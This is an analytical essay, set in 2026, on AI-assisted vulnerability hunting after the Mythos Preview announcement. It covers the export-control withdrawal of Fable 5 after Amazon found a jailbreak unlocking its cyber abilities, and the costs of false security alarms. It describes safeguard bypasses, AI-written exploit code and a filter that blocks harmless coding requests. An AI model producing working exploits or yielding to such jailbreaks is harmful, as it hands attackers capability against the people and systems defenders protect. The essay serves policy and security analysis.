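Within two days of the announcement, Fort had tested eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the flaws Anthropic showcased (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, which sells a competing system. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model worked it out in full, but another classified the code as safe.

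Fort had made the job easier by picking out the faulty function beforehand and explaining what it did. Mythos Preview had to find such functions among thousands of files. Fort acknowledged this, and on 9 April he added an awkward result. After a reader's challenge, AISLE had given six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

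False alarms matter enormously in a search. Suppose a share q of functions are flawed, and a model catches a fraction s of the flawed ones but also flags a fraction f of the sound ones. For every real flaw it finds, it will raise

f(1 − q) / (s × q)

false alarms. If one function in a thousand is flawed (an invented figure) and the model catches every one, a false alarm rate of 12 in 18 means 666 false alarms for each real flaw. A freshly repaired function is probably harder to judge than ordinary code, but even a rate of 5% would mean 50.

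AISLE answers that good software around the model can filter out these mistakes, and later results support this. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. The tally is small and comes from an interested party, but it covers complete searches of real software. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, describes how the researcher Niels Provos reproduced Mythos-type findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which anyone could buy.

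These results weaken the idea that a company needed Mythos Preview to find its flaws. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), security expert Phil Venables joked that firms that had panicked over not getting access ran an ordinary model on their code and "freaked out anyway". The evidence is weaker for writing attacks. Fort's small models suggested plausible ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE didn't test them, and Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show open models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

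The critics' best argument, though, makes the warning more urgent for an operator. If a model costing eleven cents can do part of the work, attackers don't have to wait for a leak or a Chinese equivalent. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of questionable skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both older than Mythos Preview.

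### The April claims in December

| Claim in April | Evidence at the time | By December |
|---|---|---|
| Better than nearly all people at exploiting flaws | 181 attacks against 2 for the older model | AISI's tests supported a large advance, and newer models have gone further |
| Thousands of serious flaws | 198 reviewed reports | Probably true, but the model rated many flaws too severely |
| Untrained people can use it to attack software | Anecdotes | Plausible, given what a weak hacker did with older models |
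| Similar models will spread soon | Reasoning about general progress | True: GPT-5.5 matched AISI's April result in about a month |
| Effects could be severe | Reasoning | Many more known flaws and somewhat faster attacks, but no clear link between AI and the worst disruptions |

The last row is the hardest to judge. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the year's count of published flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people hunting for flaws with AI, although the records don't show how the flaws were found. Anthropic's open-source reports had produced only 230 of these records, but its partners have added others for flaws in their own products.

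The number of flaws that need urgent patching barely grew. That supports the sceptics, because most of the extra discoveries seem to have added work without adding much immediate danger. But attackers got faster, taking a median of 80 days to exploit a flaw after its publication in VulnCheck's figures for January to June 2026, down from 120 days the year before.

By the autumn, researchers were also making serious discoveries with other companies' models. In October, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, which many websites run on. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the embargo on the fix broke more than six hours early. A month later, a researcher at the security company Calif found a critical flaw in Java with another OpenAI model. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that finding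 the flaw took an hour and writing an attack took two more, with less than $200 of computing. Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would spread has held up very well.

Within six days in November, Microsoft 365 went down for nearly a day, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the country for over four hours, and the NSA's classified network failed. Many people assumed they were under attack. Lichtenberg found that no company or agency had called any of these incidents an attack, and that most had happened during changes or repairs. Microsoft blamed a bug in a July update, and the transport secretary blamed a contractor replacing cables.

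Lists of the month's disasters blur this distinction. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists the grounded flights and the Microsoft outage alongside a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and several data breaches. A reader who counts every item as evidence of AI attacks will badly overestimate such attacks.

Some of the disruption may have come from the response to the warnings. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and that reporting on the November outages suggests the rush to patch is breaking things. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also acknowledged that patching can briefly disrupt a system. If so, operators that patched without testing suffered disruption because they moved as fast as everyone had been urging since April. This disruption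 may soon ease, as Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the number of patches had peaked.

Anthropic was right about what its model could do and how soon others would follow. It overstated how reliably the model could judge severity, and its announcement made access to Mythos Preview look more necessary than it was. An operator that used the April announcement as a reason to clear its backlog made a good decision, whether or not it believed the marketing.

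### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for vetted partners and has fewer. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. It reached the government partly by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The times given below for 12 June come from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

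| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the finding |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. Eastern | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
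| 16 June | The talks have ended without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations have Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, and the company couldn't check its users' nationality. The order was the US government's first use of export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

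### Three accounts of one report

The White House blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as the finding. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the matter seriously enough. An official also said Anthropic had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

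The government had some support from industry. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround while testing the release that unlocked all of Mythos 5's cyber abilities. The report gave no details of the other companies' tests, so it isn't clear how much their results add to Amazon's.

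That night, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It had also reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and it considered the flaws Fable 5 had identified minor and already known. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could identify them too. The statement omitted the relevant fact that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June.

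Katie Moussouris, the security expert who later criticised Gold Eagle, is apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report and described it publicly. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the models on code with known flaws and on new code with planted flaws. She thought Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work and that removing this ability would make the model worse for defenders. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

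Her account is valuable, but Anthropic chose her to read the report. She said the company was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She couldn't assess anything the government knew from other sources. Nolan notes that Semafor reported officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

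Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have been more the trigger for the order than the underlying reason for it.

The April announcement probably contributed too. An official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had spent two months explaining why Mythos-class models were dangerous, and in June a finding about a "Mythos-class" model sounded alarming before anyone had looked at the details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* discusses the view that Anthropic had invited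 the government's reaction. Anthropic and Moussouris both dispute the claim in Fox Business that the workaround unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a fuller comparison, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small, older Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration attack. These are Anthropic's own tests, but the results agree with Moussouris's reading and strongly suggest that the finding itself was minor.

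The government lifted the controls after 18 days. As concessions, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes these commitments as the condition for dropping the licence requirement. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

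Defenders still faced problems after the models came back. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way while attackers carry on. An exaggerated warning can cause lasting problems like this because nobody wants to be the person who loosens a safeguard after a national security scare.

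### One day to act, 18 to settle it

Amazon's finding went from Jassy to Bessent and led to a binding order in about a day, whereas CISA had waited 64 days just to get Mythos Preview. Amazon's finding moved faster because a chief executive brought it to a cabinet secretary. None of the published accounts describes CAISI, the government's own testers, rerunning Amazon's test before the order went out.

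There was a case for hurrying, because Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If Amazon really had unlocked everything that Mythos 5 could do, each extra hour would have given attackers more time to use it. But the essential check, whether GPT-5.5 could also do what Amazon's report described, was quick. Anthropic had already confirmed that it could by the night of 12 June, and CAISI, which had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could have run the same comparison over a weekend.

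The order hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws in their own systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could discourage developers from being open with the government. Inside Amazon, staff joked that their company had "snitched". The next researcher with an inconclusive result may well hesitate to report it, and early warning depends on such reports.

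### The cost of each error

Let p be the chance that a warning is right, L the loss from ignoring it if it is, and C the cost of acting on it if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when the expected loss from ignoring the warning is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

In a hypothetical example, a water company can disconnect an industrial controller from the internet for $1,000, and an attack through that controller would cost it $1 million. The company should disconnect it if the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. A government in the same example would do $100 million of damage by withdrawing a safe model and prevent $900 million by withdrawing a dangerous one, so it should act only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. The same uncertain warning can therefore justify cheap precautions at thousands of utilities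 without justifying the model's withdrawal.

C should include lost credibility, which is easy to leave out because its effects come later. When an official raises a false alarm, every hospital that reads it becomes less attentive and responds more slowly to the next official's warning. An agency that issues many warnings therefore has more reason to be careful than a company that issues one.

Dismissing a true warning wastes time. A sceptical bank that ignored Anthropic's claims would have lost six days if it waited for AISI's evaluation on 13 April, and 45 days if it waited for the larger sample of reviewed flaws on 22 May. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), so a bank that waited 45 days could have patched most of a typical backlog in that time. Attackers are much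 faster. The security company Dream watched one build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw became public.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who get too many warnings, especially false ones, to respond more slowly or stop responding. The clearest example in software maintenance is curl, a widely used program whose maintainer was dealing with false reports well before Mythos Preview. Fort blames those reports for the end of the project's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws.

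Most of the evidence about security teams shows that they are overloaded. In August Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said the backlog of flaws awaiting repair was larger than ever, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy in which prices rise but output doesn't, because warnings are multiplying while the capacity to repair flaws stays roughly flat. An overloaded team may still believe every warning and need more staff to act on them, whereas a team that has grown tired of warnings and stopped believing them needs better ones.

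Timing is another reason for caution, because the median time to patch a critical flaw in Verizon's data rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, before the Mythos announcement. To measure fatigue, CISA could compare how quickly the same organisations fix similar flaws before and after a series of alarming notices about threats that did not materialise.

The language of the warnings may make things worse. Hendrix and Faler counted at least 25 names for the surge in flaws, including "vulnpocalypse", "bugmageddon" and "patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led a vulnerability response branch at CISA, argued in August that people find it harder to act on a serious threat with a silly name, particularly if everyone talks as though it can't be solved. She offered no data, but advice like "disconnect this controller" gives a tired reader a task they can finish, unlike "prepare for the vulnpocalypse".

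### Checks before acting

An official who receives an alarming result could learn a lot in a day by asking three things.

| Check | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Can older or cheaper models do the same? | Partly: they could spot some of the flaws, but not match its record at writing attacks | Yes, in every case that Anthropic tested |
| Has somebody else repeated the test? | AISI ran its own tests and published them within six days | Five other companies reportedly found the workaround too, but there was no published repeat before the order |
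| What were the test conditions? | AISI's networks had no active defenders | Amazon used code with known or planted flaws |

The comparison with older models is the easiest to make and would have helped most in June. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks on four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The comparison with older models is close to the first measure. Anthropic would benefit from a scale on which its own recent problem scores low, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft it, and the government could apply the same measures without accepting anyone else's scores.

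The comparison can mislead too. If every model on sale can do something dangerous, the newest one adds little danger, and an official might wrongly conclude that there is none. That would have been a bad mistake in April, when Fort's cheap models were a reason for hospitals to hurry. The comparison shows whether restricting one model makes sense, but not whether operators should prepare.

The second evaluator should be someone neither side picked. Moussouris was well qualified, but a suspicious official could dismiss her because Anthropic had sent her the report. CAISI or AISI would have been harder to dismiss. Evaluators also need the original material, since they can't test a verbal summary like the one the government gave Anthropic.

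An official can use the test conditions to judge who should worry. AISI's result was most relevant to organisations with weak defences and no one monitoring the network. Amazon used known and planted flaws, so its report did not show Fable 5 finding new ones in software that people rely on.

If officials still can't wait for the answers, they can limit the damage from being wrong. The Commerce Department could have restricted Fable 5 for 72 hours and told CAISI to finish the comparison before the order expired. Anthropic's customers would still have lost access over the weekend, but they could have had the model back by Monday evening unless the results justified keeping it offline.
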